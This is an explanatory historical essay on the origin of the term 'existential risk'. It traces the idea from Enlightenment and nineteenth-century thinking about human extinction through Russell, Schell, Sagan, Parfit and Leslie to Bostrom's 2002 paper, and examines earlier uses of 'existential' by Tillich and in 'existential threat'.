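# Where the Term "Existential Risk" Came From, and Who First Developed the Idea

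## What is being traced, and what would count as evidence

An existential risk, or "x-risk", is a risk of human extinction or of some other disaster that would permanently and drastically reduce what humanity could become. The term has spread from philosophy into disaster research and, since 2022, into United States law. Most accounts of its origin begin with the philosopher Nick Bostrom and his paper *Existential Risks* (2002), which had a first version in 2001. In *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review for the United Nations disaster office and the International Science Council, Sundaram and Mani (2025) write that Bostrom "first coined" the term. Contributors to LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and risks from AI, write that he "introduced the term" in the 2002 paper. Oxford University, where he worked for about two decades, lists the concept first among the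 things he is best known for.

This may well be right about the phrase, but people who repeat it tend to confuse four questions: who first used the words, who first had the idea that the whole human future could be lost, who turned that idea into a field of research with institutes and a literature, and what politics these people held.

The term and the idea can have different origins, because a novelist can describe the death of the last human being without having a term for it. People can also use the term without the idea, as when a company chairman speaks of an existential risk to the railways. Confusing the two is seriously misleading when the question is about politics. If everyone who used the phrase in 2001 turned out to have voted the same way, a reader would learn something about a few dozen people, but very little about the fear of extinction, which is much older than they are,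 or about the research field, which now includes people who study volcanoes.

### The terms

Three imagined disasters help to distinguish the terms. In the first, a pandemic kills one person in ten, which today would mean more than 800 million deaths. This is a global catastrophe. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm on a global scale, including harm from which humanity would recover. The term has no exact threshold. Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed at Oxford, did not count a disaster with 10,000 deaths, such as a major earthquake, as a global catastrophe. Many people in the field use a rough threshold of a tenth of the world's population, which Sundaram and Mani call arbitrary, and some prefer a quarter. The influenza of 1918 falls short of a tenth even on the highest estimate of 100 million deaths, which was 5.4 per cent of the people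 then alive.

Suppose next that the pandemic kills everyone. That would be human extinction, the clearest case of an existential catastrophe.

Now suppose that, instead of the pandemic, a tyranny takes over the whole world, with surveillance so good that nobody can ever overthrow it. Billions of people go on living, but Bostrom still counts a stable, repressive world regime as an existential disaster, because it would never end and so would close off nearly everything humanity might have gone on to do. He puts "a Nazi-style Reich lasting for a decade" among the endurable risks, since humanity could eventually recover from it, and adds that "endurable" does not mean acceptable.

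Not everyone would count the tyranny as an existential risk, as he does. In 2022 the United States Congress passed a law, now in the U.S. Code's title on *Domestic Security*, that defines existential risk as the potential for an outcome resulting in human extinction, which excludes the eternal tyranny. Sundaram and Mani define it as extinction or the irreversible collapse of society, which leaves the case unclear, since a tyranny that lasts forever has not collapsed. Others know the wider meaning but set it aside for convenience. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025), for example, treats existential risk and extinction risk as interchangeable in his review *Extinction of the human species*.

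The Future of Humanity Institute, in an explanation quoted by contributors to LessWrong, says that "humanity" need not mean the biological species. If people gradually evolved into something else, *Homo sapiens* would be gone, but the change might not be a catastrophe.

These differences affect the history as well as the vocabulary. A search for the first person to imagine human extinction soon leads to nineteenth-century poets. Tracing the wider idea, that humanity might survive and still lose most of its future, requires different evidence, and there is probably less of it. *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk*, from the podcast Hear This Idea, describes the realisation that humanity's entire potential could be cut short as surprisingly recent. Moynihan, a historian of ideas, found many books on the history of the apocalypse but none on the history of human extinction, so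 he wrote one.

### Bostrom and the ideas around him

Nick Bostrom is a Swedish philosopher, born in 1973. He studied philosophy, mathematics, logic and AI in Gothenburg, then philosophy and physics in Stockholm and computational neuroscience in London. He received his doctorate from the London School of Economics in 2000 with a thesis, *Observational selection effects and probability*, on how to reason when something has filtered the evidence we can see. In an example from his later work, life's survival on Earth is less reassuring than it looks, because nobody lives on the planets where life died out early. He taught at Yale from 2000 to 2002, then moved to Oxford, where he founded the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005 and ran it until it closed in 2024.

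Four bodies of thought recur in discussions of his work. One is transhumanism, the view that people should be free to use technology to go beyond present human biological limits, for example by slowing ageing or raising intelligence. In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of research on existential risk, Beard and Torres (2024) say a transhumanist community formed in the late 1980s and the 1990s, with help from the internet.

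Total utilitarianism is the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of wellbeing, so extra happy lives add value. Some utilitarians reject it. Beard and Torres note that the philosopher Jan Narveson, for example, wanted to make people happy but was neutral about creating more happy people.

Effective altruism is a movement, organised from about 2009, whose members try to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. As it grew, interest in existential risk and support for work on it also increased greatly.

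Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Sundaram and Mani describe it as an effort to maximise total human wellbeing by focusing on the far future. They thereby include total utilitarianism in the definition, although a person can care about the far future for other reasons.

A movement that took shape around 2009 cannot have been the source of a paper written in 2001. Transhumanism and utilitarianism are both older than the paper, but the dates alone don't show whether Bostrom drew on them, or for what.

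### Finding a first use

The earliest known use of a phrase is only the earliest that anyone has found. A single document with an earlier date can overturn it, and a search that finds no earlier use proves little, because no search covers everything. Sundaram and Mani searched two large databases of academic writing for "existential risk", up to 2024. Scopus yielded 455 documents and Web of Science 244, so a researcher who used only Web of Science would have found little more than half as many as one who used Scopus. They add that much of the field's writing is in online forums, unpublished reports and shared documents, which such databases don't cover.

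A search for the term also returns irrelevant results, because business writers use "existential risk" for threats to an industry. Somebody has to read each result and decide what its author meant. "First use" can therefore mean the first time anyone joined the two words, the first time anyone used them for a threat to humanity as a whole, or the first time anyone defined them, and a different person may have done each.

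Bostrom's wording does not settle whether he coined the term. After sorting risks by how many people they affect and how badly, he writes of those that are both global and terminal: ["I shall call these existential risks"](). He could have written the same sentence to fix the meaning of a phrase he had picked up elsewhere.

In his *Curriculum Vitae*, Bostrom lists existential risk among the ideas that his work "pioneered". This claim, made long afterwards by an interested party, is about the concept, and he does not say there that he coined the term.

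The number of people who tell the same story also adds little evidence. If ten writers all took it from the 2002 paper, or from one another, they count as one source. Retelling also introduces errors. Beard and Torres divide the field's history into three "waves" and put Bostrom's paper in the first, but Sundaram and Mani, summarising an earlier version of that history, put it in the second. The LessWrong page dates another of his papers, "Astronomical Waste", to 2002, but it came out in 2003. Even originals need care. The copy of *Existential Risks* on Bostrom's website has "Oxford University" under his name, although he was teaching at Yale in 2001, so at least part of the page seems to be later than the text. Later accounts are useful for finding leads and learning what people believe, but a historian has to go back to the documents to establish dates.

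### Showing influence

Lord Byron reportedly once wondered in conversation whether people might use steam power to hurl mountains at an approaching comet. Beard and Torres retell this in their account of early thinking about extinction. Nearly two centuries later, Bostrom discussed meeting an asteroid with a rocket and a nuclear bomb. The similarity is no reason to think that Bostrom got his idea from Byron, because anyone who worries about a large object heading for Earth will eventually think of knocking it aside.

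Resemblance, then, is not influence. To show influence takes a citation, a contact or testimony, and each has its limits.

A citation shows that an author knew a work by a certain date, and often what he used it for. Bostrom cites *The End of the World*, a 1996 book by the philosopher John Leslie, on the size of the world's plutonium stock, past mass extinctions and the ethics of human extinction. He also cites it for the Doomsday argument, a probabilistic argument that is meant to show that humanity is more likely to die out soon than people suppose. These citations are strong evidence that Bostrom had read Leslie closely, but not that he took his definition from him. Authors also cite arguments they disagree with, and Bostrom thinks it is a mistake to apply the Doomsday argument to our actual situation.

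Acknowledgements and mailing-list archives are evidence of contact. Bostrom thanks Leslie for comments on the paper and the philosopher Peter Singer for discussions, but the acknowledgement doesn't show what Singer said or whether it changed the paper. The archive of the Extropians, a transhumanist group known for its mailing list, contains a message from Bostrom headed *RE: PhD-thesis on Observational Selection Effects*, sent from his address at the London School of Economics. The message shows that he discussed his thesis with other subscribers in the years around his doctorate. It doesn't show whether he learned from them or they learned from him, and being on the list doesn't mean he shared their beliefs.

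Testimony can fill that gap, because a person may say where an idea came from. But memory fades and people like to look original or well connected, so a remark made at the time is better evidence than an interview twenty years later. A writer's silence about sources is the hardest evidence to interpret, because phrases spread in conversation and a writer can forget having heard one.

### Dating a field

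Who founded the field depends on what counts as a field. Beard and Torres date existential risk studies, as a unified area of research, to Bostrom's 2002 paper, while crediting Leslie and the astronomer Martin Rees with important work towards it. In *A Brief History of Existential Risk*, Beard and Bronson (2023) tell the story through people who tried to avert nuclear war, environmental breakdown and dangerous technologies over the previous seventy-five years, or since the 1940s. The two accounts, both co-written by SJ Beard, are compatible because the first covers when scholars began to treat these dangers as a single subject and the second covers who had been working on them.

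University and institute records can establish when a centre opened, who worked there and sometimes who funded it, though an institute can open long after the idea it studies first appeared.

Counts of publications and citations measure how far a literature has spread. Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) used them in *The state of global catastrophic risk research* and found that the field had grown considerably over two decades. Such counts can show which papers later researchers built on, but not that the most cited paper was the first to contain the idea. Researchers cite the statement they find most useful, and an earlier, clumsier one may be forgotten.

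### Ancestry and truth

Political claims about existential risk often combine assertions about what the concept assumes, whose interests it suits and where it came from, and these need different kinds of support. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) argues that the field's dominant approach defines existential risk through utilitarian, transhumanist and longtermist assumptions, and that this approach suits the interests of elites who add to the danger. A reader can test the claim about assumptions against the definitions. A claim that the concept descends from some earlier movement is historical and, like any other claim of influence, needs citations, contacts or testimony at every link in the chain. Showing that one person held both views, or that two groups shared a worry, is not enough.

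Even a sound history of where the concept came from would not show that the concept is mistaken. Suppose a weapons laboratory first drew attention to asteroid impacts because it hoped to build bombs for deflecting them. That would be a good reason to check the laboratory's figures, but the laboratory's motive would not affect how likely an impact is.

A critic can still use the term's origins to decide where to look. The extinction part of Bostrom's definition needs no premise about enhancing human beings, and members of Congress could write it into law without one. The part about lost potential requires some view of what would have been worth achieving, and a writer's other commitments can influence that view without being stated.

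## Earlier writings on human extinction

Bostrom's idea of an existential risk combines several older ideas, which different people developed over more than two centuries. One is that humanity could die out from natural causes, as other species have, and another is that people could cause their own extinction. Some writers added that extinction would be uniquely bad because it would eliminate the whole human future, others that its possible causes should be considered together, and others that preventing it should take priority over most other aims. Someone can hold one of these views without the rest; a campaigner against nuclear war, for example, may take no interest in asteroids.

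### Why extinction was hard to imagine

Stories about the end of the world are ancient, but humanity usually survives in them. In the Mesopotamian flood myth, which Beard and Torres think may be the first story anyone wrote down, two people survive. Greek and Roman philosophers imagined greater destruction, though not permanent loss. Plato wrote of cataclysms that had swept away earlier humanities, as Moynihan (2020) recounts in *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction*, and Lucretius thought that our world might perish. Both expected whatever was destroyed to return eventually.

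Fossils might have shaken this confidence much sooner than they did. According to Hear This Idea, medieval scholars took them for jokes of nature, stones that happened to resemble animals. The naturalist John Ray later noticed that some fossils matched no known species, but supposed the missing creatures still lived in some unexplored region. The French zoologist Georges Cuvier made that hard to believe by showing that enormous bones from Siberia and North America belonged to mammoths and mastodons. By 1800 he had identified 23 extinct species.

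People could accept that mammoths had died out and still think humanity was safe. In *Every Day Feels Like a Funeral*, Torres (2026) argues that Christian belief in immortal souls and in humanity's place in God's plan for the end of time made human extinction unthinkable. Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859) weakened the belief that humanity could not go extinct by placing humans in the same natural history as other animals. But it may have reassured people at first. According to Moynihan, early evolutionists expected steady progress, and people worried less that humanity would disappear than that it would degenerate.

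Fiction about human extinction predates Darwin's work. Lord Byron wrote his poem "Darkness", about an Earth on which everything has died, in 1816, the year after the eruption of Mount Tambora in Indonesia. His friend Mary Shelley published *The Last Man* in 1826. In her novel, a plague and other disasters kill everyone except the narrator, Lionel, towards the end of the twenty-first century. Unlike in Byron's poem, the rest of nature survives, which is closer to what a biologist means by extinction. Jean-Baptiste Cousin de Grainville had already published a novel with the same title in 1805, about a humanity that dwindles through infertility.

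### The Enlightenment or the nineteenth century?

Moynihan dates the idea of human extinction to the Enlightenment. He finds people speculating about it as a natural event from the 1750s, although many were confident that humans would evolve again. In the 1770s the philosopher Baron d'Holbach wrote that if the Earth were destroyed, our species would disappear with it for good. In 1773 the astronomer Joseph Lalande calculated how likely a comet was to hit the Earth, applying probability theory to a global disaster.

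Torres dates the change to the nineteenth century, when people began to accept "for the first time in all of Western history" that humanity might be destructible. Beard and Torres likewise start with the artists of the early nineteenth century. Their chapter's opening summary gives "latter 19th century", but this is a slip, since their own examples, Byron and Shelley, are from early in the century.

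Part of the disagreement comes from what each side counts as extinction. Torres separates "demographic extinction", in which every human being disappears but perhaps not forever, from "terminal extinction", which is permanent. The Greek philosopher Xenophanes believed in the temporary kind, with humanity vanishing and returning in each cosmic cycle. This distinction rules out many of the speculators of the 1750s, but not d'Holbach, who had a permanent loss in mind. Moynihan therefore has the better case about who first stated the idea. Torres's date is easier to defend as the time when the idea spread, because one philosopher's view doesn't show that many people shared it, and Moynihan himself dates extinction's arrival in popular fiction only to the 1810s.

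Torres and Moynihan also disagree about what had kept the idea of human extinction from spreading earlier. Torres mainly blames Christianity, and holds that the idea could spread once belief declined. Moynihan blames a broader assumption, shared by pagans, Christians and many early astronomers, that the universe never permanently loses anything of value. Even people who no longer placed Earth at the centre of the universe could suppose that other planets were full of beings like us, so that the loss of one world hardly mattered. The two explanations are compatible, and their dates are only about fifty years apart. By either account, the bare idea of human extinction is at least about 180 years older than Bostrom's paper.

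### Extinction by human action

In the early 1850s physicists discovered the second law of thermodynamics, from which they concluded that the Earth would one day become too cold for life. This gave the idea of extinction a scientific basis, but nobody could do anything to prevent it. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote in 1903 that all human achievement was "destined to extinction in the vast death of the solar system". Half a century later he was campaigning against nuclear war, which might cause extinction within years but which governments could prevent.

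Writers speculated about humanity destroying itself before anyone could build the devices they imagined. According to Moynihan, the first was the Russian prince Vladimir Odoevsky, who in 1844 imagined an overcrowded humanity that runs out of resources and blows itself up. In the 1860s, Jules Verne had a character predict that an immense boiler would explode and destroy the Earth, and Samuel Butler wrote about a catastrophe that autonomous machines might cause. By 1950, the physicist Leo Szilard could describe a real possibility. He warned in a letter to the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that someone could rig a hydrogen bomb to produce enough fallout to kill everyone on Earth, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of existential risk*.

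Russell warned a mass audience of the danger on 23 December 1954 in a BBC broadcast, "Man's Peril". According to McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest*, he thought the first step towards averting it was an authoritative statement by scientists. He obtained one the following July, *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955), whose eleven signatories included Albert Einstein. It said that a war with hydrogen bombs "might quite possibly put an end to the human race". Beard and Torres, and also Beard and Bronson, omit "quite" when they quote this, which makes the warning sound weaker.

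The Russell-Einstein Manifesto of 1955 distinguished between a global catastrophe and human extinction, though not in those terms, 47 years before Bostrom published his classification of risks. It said that the world might recover within a few centuries if a war killed everyone in London, New York and Moscow, and it counted such a loss among the "minor disasters", separate from universal death. Researchers still use this distinction.

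How a nuclear war could kill everyone remained uncertain. The journalist Jonathan Schell collected the evidence in "A Republic of Insects and Grass", the first part of his 1982 book on the subject. He drew heavily on a 1975 report by the National Academy of Sciences and focused largely on the ozone layer. If nuclear explosions destroyed enough of it, ultraviolet light could blind animals and insects worldwide, scald crops and kill the tiny organisms on which ocean life depends. He expected only modest cooling, at most about one degree Fahrenheit from the loss of ozone and another from dust and smoke. Schell concluded that a full-scale war could cause human extinction, and that it would be misleading either to call this certain or to rule it out.

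The astronomer Carl Sagan soon made a stronger case in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe* (1983), which reported calculations he had made with four colleagues. According to these calculations, soot from burning cities would block sunlight and cause a long period of severe cold, with effects reaching the Southern Hemisphere. Sagan put the threshold for such a catastrophe "very roughly" at 500 to 2,000 warheads, when the United States and the Soviet Union together had close to 50,000 nuclear weapons. Even so, the biologists he quoted concluded only that they could not exclude human extinction.

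### The loss of the future

None of this explains why killing everyone should be so much worse than killing nearly everyone. The manifesto touched on this by contrasting "continual progress in happiness, knowledge, and wisdom" with universal death. But its signatories thought most people found "mankind" too vague and abstract to care about, so they stressed the danger to readers and their children and grandchildren.

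In *The Methods of Ethics*, the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick considered what would happen if everyone refused to have children, and called this "the greatest of conceivable crimes from a Utilitarian point of view". Nobody in his example dies early, so the crime lies entirely in the happiness that never comes to exist. Beard and Torres credit Sidgwick as the first to see extinction this way. Hear This Idea dates the remark to 1874, when the book first appeared, while Timelines Wiki gives 1907, the date of a later edition published seven years after Sidgwick's death.

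Schell (1982), in *The fate of the Earth*, used two imagined disasters to separate the deaths of living people from the loss of future generations. In one, a nuclear war kills billions of people but leaves a few million survivors, who may in time repopulate the Earth. In the other, a chemical sterilises everyone but does no other harm, so nobody's life is shortened but the species dies out. The second disaster is Sidgwick's case without the choice, whether or not Schell knew of it. A nuclear war that killed everyone would cause both losses, and Schell feared that people would be so overwhelmed by the deaths that they would overlook the missing generations. In a reappraisal of his work, van Munster and Sylvest write that he came to see extinction as a defining feature of the nuclear age.

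Another argument in *The fate of the Earth* is less convincing. Schell reasoned that extinction would be an infinite loss, that any fraction of infinity is still infinite, and that people must therefore treat a risk of extinction as if it were a certainty. But if every chance of extinction were infinitely and therefore equally bad, a government would have no reason to reduce the risk from one in two to one in a billion.

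Sagan gave a finite estimate of the loss from extinction by counting future generations. He was responding to the claim that the death of everyone differs from several hundred million deaths by only a factor of ten. He assumed a constant population, a lifespan of about 100 years, and a future of ten million years, which he took to be typical of a successful species. That allows 100,000 successive lifetimes. With about five billion people alive at a time, 500 trillion people would be yet to come, a million times the death toll of a war that kills 500 million.

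Sagan's total depends heavily on how long humanity is assumed to last. If it lasted a billion years, the same calculation would give 50 quadrillion people. Besides the number of people, Sagan mentioned the loss of culture, science, and what our ancestors' lives had contributed to the future. He also knew Schell's book and named it among the works that critics had called disreputable.

### Parfit's comparison

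The best-known version of the argument comes from the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit, in the last pages of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He asked readers to compare three outcomes:

1. Peace.
2. A nuclear war that kills 99% of the people in the world.
3. A nuclear war that kills 100%.

Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. Each outcome is worse than the one before, and he asked which of the two differences is greater. He thought that most people would choose the difference between peace and the 99% war. If only deaths matter, that difference is 99 times as large as the other. Parfit himself believed that the difference between the 99% war and the 100% war was "very much greater".

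Parfit's reason was that the survivors of a war that killed 99% of people could still go on to live out the rest of civilisation's possible history, while a war that killed everyone would end it. He wrote that the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, and that civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If the whole of this possible history lasted a day, everything so far would have taken a fraction of a second.

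Parfit expected two different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians would agree because extinction would vastly reduce the possible sum of happiness. Others see little value in a mere sum of happiness and care instead about the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world. They would agree because the highest achievements of these kinds probably lie in the future. His argument about the lost future therefore doesn't depend on total utilitarianism, which matters for later claims about what the concept of existential risk assumes.

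A common objection is that nobody would be left to miss the future. Anyone who shares Narveson's neutrality about creating happy people would say that a war that kills everyone does not harm the people it prevents from existing, because they never exist to be worse off. On this view, the last 1% of deaths, which separate this war from one that kills 99% of people, would be terrible, but no worse than the same number of other deaths.

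Parfit argued against the principle behind this objection. A country's choice of energy policy affects who meets whom, and so who is born. Suppose it adopts a risky policy that causes a disaster centuries later, killing thousands of people. Under a safer policy those people would never have existed, so if their lives were worth living, the risky policy was not worse for any of them. Most people would still think the country had done something wrong, which suggests that an outcome can be bad without being worse for anyone in particular.

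That weakens the objection but does not prove Parfit's conclusion. He admitted that he had not found a theory that explained such cases and avoided what he called the Repugnant Conclusion, the view that an enormous population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller one whose members are all very happy. Someone can accept his point about energy policy, which concerns people who will exist, and still deny any duty to make sure that people exist at all.

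The comparison also assumes that the survivors would recover. One per cent of the world's population in 1984 was nearly 50 million people, which seems enough to rebuild. If they never did, the 99% war would itself have destroyed most of the future, and extinction would be worse by a much smaller margin.

Parfit's statement about what "most people" believe was a guess. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues have since surveyed 2,147 people in the United States and China for *Beliefs about the end of humanity* (2024), and found that they consider preventing extinction a priority that deserves far more resources. This is compatible with Parfit's guess, since a person may want to prevent extinction only because it would kill everyone alive.

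### One list of dangers

Most of these writers were thinking only of nuclear war. To think of existential risk as a category, someone had to group dangers that had different causes but could have the same result.

According to Moynihan, the British scientists J. B. S. Haldane and J. D. Bernal made the first coherent attempt to connect humanity's long-term potential with the threats to it, around 1930. Haldane noted that if people survived a collapse of civilisation, an advanced civilisation might never arise again. Bostrom later included this possibility, that humanity could lose its future without going extinct, in his definition of existential risk.

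A rival claim is that Alfred Korzybski's *Manhood of Humanity* (1921) was the first book to analyse existential risks as a general category and look for their root cause. Korzybski, a Polish nobleman who was wounded in the First World War, did look for a root cause. He thought that natural science advances geometrically, like 2, 4, 8, 16, while law and other social institutions advance arithmetically, like 2, 4, 6, 8. In his view, the widening gap strains society until it breaks down in war or revolution.

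Korzybski wanted to prevent another war, and this is his theory of why wars happen. It isn't a theory of extinction, and it offers one general mechanism rather than a list of separate dangers. The damage is also temporary, since the breakdown is followed by "a period of readjustment by means of violence and force". Even if any serious setback to civilisation counted as an existential risk, Korzybski would not be first, because Jan Bloch had argued before the war, in a six-volume work, that a great European war would destroy every existing political organisation. Korzybski is part of the history of worry about technology advancing faster than institutions, but he did not originate the idea of existential risk.

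Beard and Bronson describe *A Choice of Catastrophes* (1979), by the biochemist and science fiction author Isaac Asimov, as the first book-length work of non-fiction to classify and explore the whole range of possible existential catastrophes. Leslie's publisher also described *The End of the World* (1996) as "the first comprehensive survey", though it appeared 17 years after Asimov's book. Leslie's book, subtitled *The Science and Ethics of Human Extinction*, covered dangers from deadly diseases to experiments in high-energy physics. Its list of dangers was less new than its treatment of how likely extinction is and how bad it would be as parts of one subject.

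People often cite Leslie for the estimate that humanity has a 30% chance of dying out within five centuries. His own wording was more hopeful and more tentative. *Apocalypse sooner or later*, a review of the book in Times Higher Education, quotes him as inclined to say that the chance of avoiding extinction over that time was "perhaps as high as 70 per cent". The reviewer noted that, after discussing probability theory at length, Leslie chose not to combine his estimates for the separate dangers, so the 30% is an overall judgement rather than a calculated figure. In *The end is nigh*, an article from February of the same year, Leslie (1996) gave 40%, explaining that he had started at about 5% and raised his estimate because of the doomsday argument.

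### The doomsday argument

The cosmologist Brandon Carter originated the doomsday argument, and Leslie became its leading advocate. In *Risking human extinction*, Leslie (1999) observes that about a tenth of all humans ever born are alive now. Our place in the order of births is fairly ordinary if humanity ends soon, but if humanity colonises the galaxy, we may be among the first 0.001% of all humans, which would be surprising. The argument uses no information about specific threats such as bombs, viruses or asteroids.

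An example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose that either 200 billion or 200 trillion humans will ever live. After considering the known dangers, you give the smaller total a probability of only 1%. You then take into account that roughly 100 billion people came before you, so your birth rank is about 100 billion.

The argument tells you to reason as if you were a random pick from all the humans who will ever live. If the total is 200 billion, your chance of having exactly the rank you have is 1 in 200 billion. If it is 200 trillion, the chance is 1 in 200 trillion. Your rank is a thousand times likelier on the smaller total. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives:

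probability of the smaller total = (0.01 × 1,000) ÷ (0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 1) = 10 ÷ 10.99 ≈ 91%

Learning only where you fall in the order of human births raises your estimate of the risk that humanity will end fairly early from 1% to 91%.

The main objection is that the calculation uses your birth rank as evidence but ignores the fact that you exist at all. This objection relies on the premise that you are more likely to exist in a world with more people, which philosophers call the self-indication assumption. If so, your existence favours the larger total by a factor of a thousand, because that total contains a thousand times as many people. This exactly cancels the effect of your birth rank, and the probability of an early end returns to 1%. But anyone who accepts the assumption should also be almost certain, before making any astronomical observations, of whichever theory of the universe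 implies the most people. Philosophers still disagree about whether this conclusion or the original one is harder to believe.

Leslie had a different reservation, which was that the argument is weaker if the future is not yet determined, because there may then be no fact today about how many humans there will ever be. His own revision, from 5% to 40%, was milder than the one in the example, since it multiplies the odds of extinction by about 13 rather than 1,000.

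The argument doesn't identify what would kill us, but it matters to this history because it gave philosophers a professional reason to discuss extinction. One of them, Bostrom, published "The Doomsday Argument is Alive and Kicking" in *Mind* in 1999, while still a doctoral student (Harper, *Elites Against Extinction*, 2021). Together with his later citations of Leslie, this paper is good evidence that he came to the subject partly through probability theory.

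### Putting survival first

The Russell–Einstein Manifesto asked people to set aside the struggle between communism and anti-communism and think of themselves "only as members of a biological species", implicitly ranking survival above victory. The philosopher Jeff McMahan (1986) made this ranking explicit in an essay on nuclear deterrence. He examined the argument that nuclear war would be a greater evil than Soviet domination once future generations are taken into account, and defended its central assumption, that ensuring their existence is "of the utmost moral importance".

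The ranking is harder to apply than it looks because it depends on how long the domination would last. Most of humanity's future would remain if the domination eventually ended, but if it lasted forever, it would be Bostrom's eternal tyranny, and both options would mean losing that future.

Some people prioritized more than one danger. In 1983 the philosopher John Somerville founded International Philosophers for the Prevention of Nuclear Omnicide, whose stated purpose was to eliminate "nuclear and other threats to global existence". In "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", published in *WIRED* in 2000, the computer scientist Bill Joy argued that some technologies still in development might be so dangerous that people should stop developing them, even if this meant "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". Beard and Torres point out that this is a problem for anyone who hopes for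 a vast or transformed human future, because that future may depend on the technologies Joy wanted to give up.

All five thoughts were in print by 2000, and Leslie's book came closest to containing them all. Bostrom's main addition was to define the category by the loss of humanity's potential. A dash in the table means that the author is not known for the point, though he or she may still have made it.

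| Author and date | Natural extinction | Extinction by human action | Loss of the future | General list of causes | Prevention ranked above other aims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D'Holbach, 1770s | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Byron, 1816 | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Shelley, 1826 | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Odoevsky, 1844 | – | Yes | – | – | – |
| Sidgwick, 1874 | – | By refusing to have children | Yes | – | – |
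| Korzybski, 1921 | – | War, but not extinction | – | One mechanism, no list | – |
| Russell-Einstein Manifesto, 1955 | – | Yes | In part | – | Above victory in war |
| Asimov, 1979 | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – |
| Schell, 1982 | – | Yes | Yes | – | Yes, for nuclear war |
| Sagan, 1983 | – | Yes | Yes | – | In part, for nuclear war |
| Parfit, 1984 | – | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| McMahan, 1986 | – | Yes | Yes | – | Yes, for nuclear war |
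| Leslie, 1996 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | In part |
| Joy, 2000 | – | Yes | – | New technologies only | Above scientific progress |

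## The phrase before 2001

By 2000 people had written about every part of the idea under other names, such as "universal death", "omnicide" and "doomsday". There is not yet a confirmed example of the phrase "existential risk" from before 2001, either in Bostrom's sense or in any other. It would be surprising if nobody had used it in another sense, though, because theologians, strategists and journalists had all attached "existential" to similar nouns.

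### The risk of faith

The closest wording comes from Paul Tillich, a German-born Protestant theologian who worked in the United States. He drew on existentialism, a group of philosophies that start from an individual who will die and must decide how to live. In *Paul Tillich on Doubt as an Element of Faith*, an extract from the second volume of his *Systematic Theology* (1957), he writes, "The risk of faith is existential".

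Tillich contrasted two ways a Christian might be wrong. Historians might overturn something the believer had accepted about the life of Jesus. Tillich called this risk theoretical, since further research can correct the mistake. A person might also put complete trust in something that doesn't deserve it, and Tillich gave the god Dionysus and one's own nation as examples. He called this risk existential because it involves the person's whole being, and a mistake can destroy the meaning of a life. He thought it misleading even to use "risk" in the same sense for both.

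Tillich explains the idea at more length in *Dynamics of Faith*, a short book he published in the same year. He defines faith as "ultimate concern", meaning whatever a person takes most seriously, which could be God or success. He calls this commitment "the greatest risk man can run", because someone whose ultimate concern turns out to be unworthy may never recover. In the chapter *What Faith is Not*, he defines "existential" as "meaning that the whole existence of man is involved". In a lecture, he asked what a believer risks and answered, "We risk ourselves". He also wrote of "existential doubt" and "existential truth", so he, or anyone summarising him, could easily have used the phrase "existential risk".

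Tillich's idea resembles Bostrom's in that both men had in mind a total and irreversible loss. Bostrom sorts risks by scope (personal, local or global) and by whether the victims can recover. He calls a risk terminal if it would kill them or "radically reduce their potential to live the sort of life they aspire to". A ruined faith, as Tillich describes it, would be a personal terminal risk, but Bostrom reserves the word "existential" for terminal risks to all of humanity.

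Bostrom wants to reduce existential risk as far as possible, but Tillich thought that nobody could have faith without risk. He thought a government that successfully enforced religious conformity would destroy faith by removing the risk. In *The Life of Faith*, he says that risk is necessary for any creative life. He also denied that the risk of faith was a matter of probability, which is one of the three dimensions Bostrom uses to measure a risk. Bostrom's 104 references include nothing by Tillich or by the best-known existentialists, Kierkegaard, Heidegger and Sartre.

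Psychotherapists use "existential" in a related way. According to *The Present State of Existential Interventions Within Palliative Care*, the psychiatrist Irvin Yalom's existential therapy focuses on "ultimate concerns" such as death, freedom, isolation and meaninglessness. Tillich used almost the same words for a commitment, whereas Yalom means hard facts that everybody faces. Death in this sense is a certainty rather than a risk, and the patient's problem is how to live with knowing that. Nothing links this literature to Bostrom either.

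### Threats to states, and the bomb

"Existential threat" is much closer to "existential risk." According to Timelines Wiki, it began to spread during the Cold War, between the 1960s and the 1980s, and spread quickly in the 1990s and early 2000s. These dates are rough and don't show who used the phrase first. It is especially common in arguments about Israel, where it means an enemy or weapon that could destroy the country. Business writers use similar language about threats to a company's survival, but no dated example of "existential risk" in that sense from before 2001 is confirmed.

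After the attack on *Charlie Hebdo* in January 2015, Wordsworth, a language columnist for *The Spectator*, pointed out that the grammar of "existential threat" is odd. The phrase means a threat to existence rather than a threat that exists, yet an Islamist threat is not a threat to Islamists, and an intentional threat is not a threat to anyone's intentions. When a journalist wrote of the "existential threat of global warming", Wordsworth asked whose existence was in danger and concluded that the phrase had come to mean little more than "deadly threat".

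Anyone used to this odd construction could have understood "existential risk" at once, since they only had to replace a country with humanity. Bostrom classifies the destruction of a single people as a local terminal risk, one step below an existential risk.

But the comparison explains only half of Bostrom's definition, which also covers an eternal tyranny, under which humanity would still exist. A reader who knew only "existential threat" would take "existential risk" to mean a risk of extinction, which is how Congress defined it in 2022.

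McGeorge Bundy, who had been national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, introduced the term "existential deterrence" in 1983. He argued that large nuclear arsenals deter an attack simply by existing, whatever the two sides' detailed plans for using them, because no leader can be sure that a war would stay limited. "Existential" here refers to the existence of the weapons, while in "existential threat" it refers to the existence of whoever is threatened. Bundy may have made the adjective more familiar to people who read about nuclear war, but he did not use it in Bostrom's sense.

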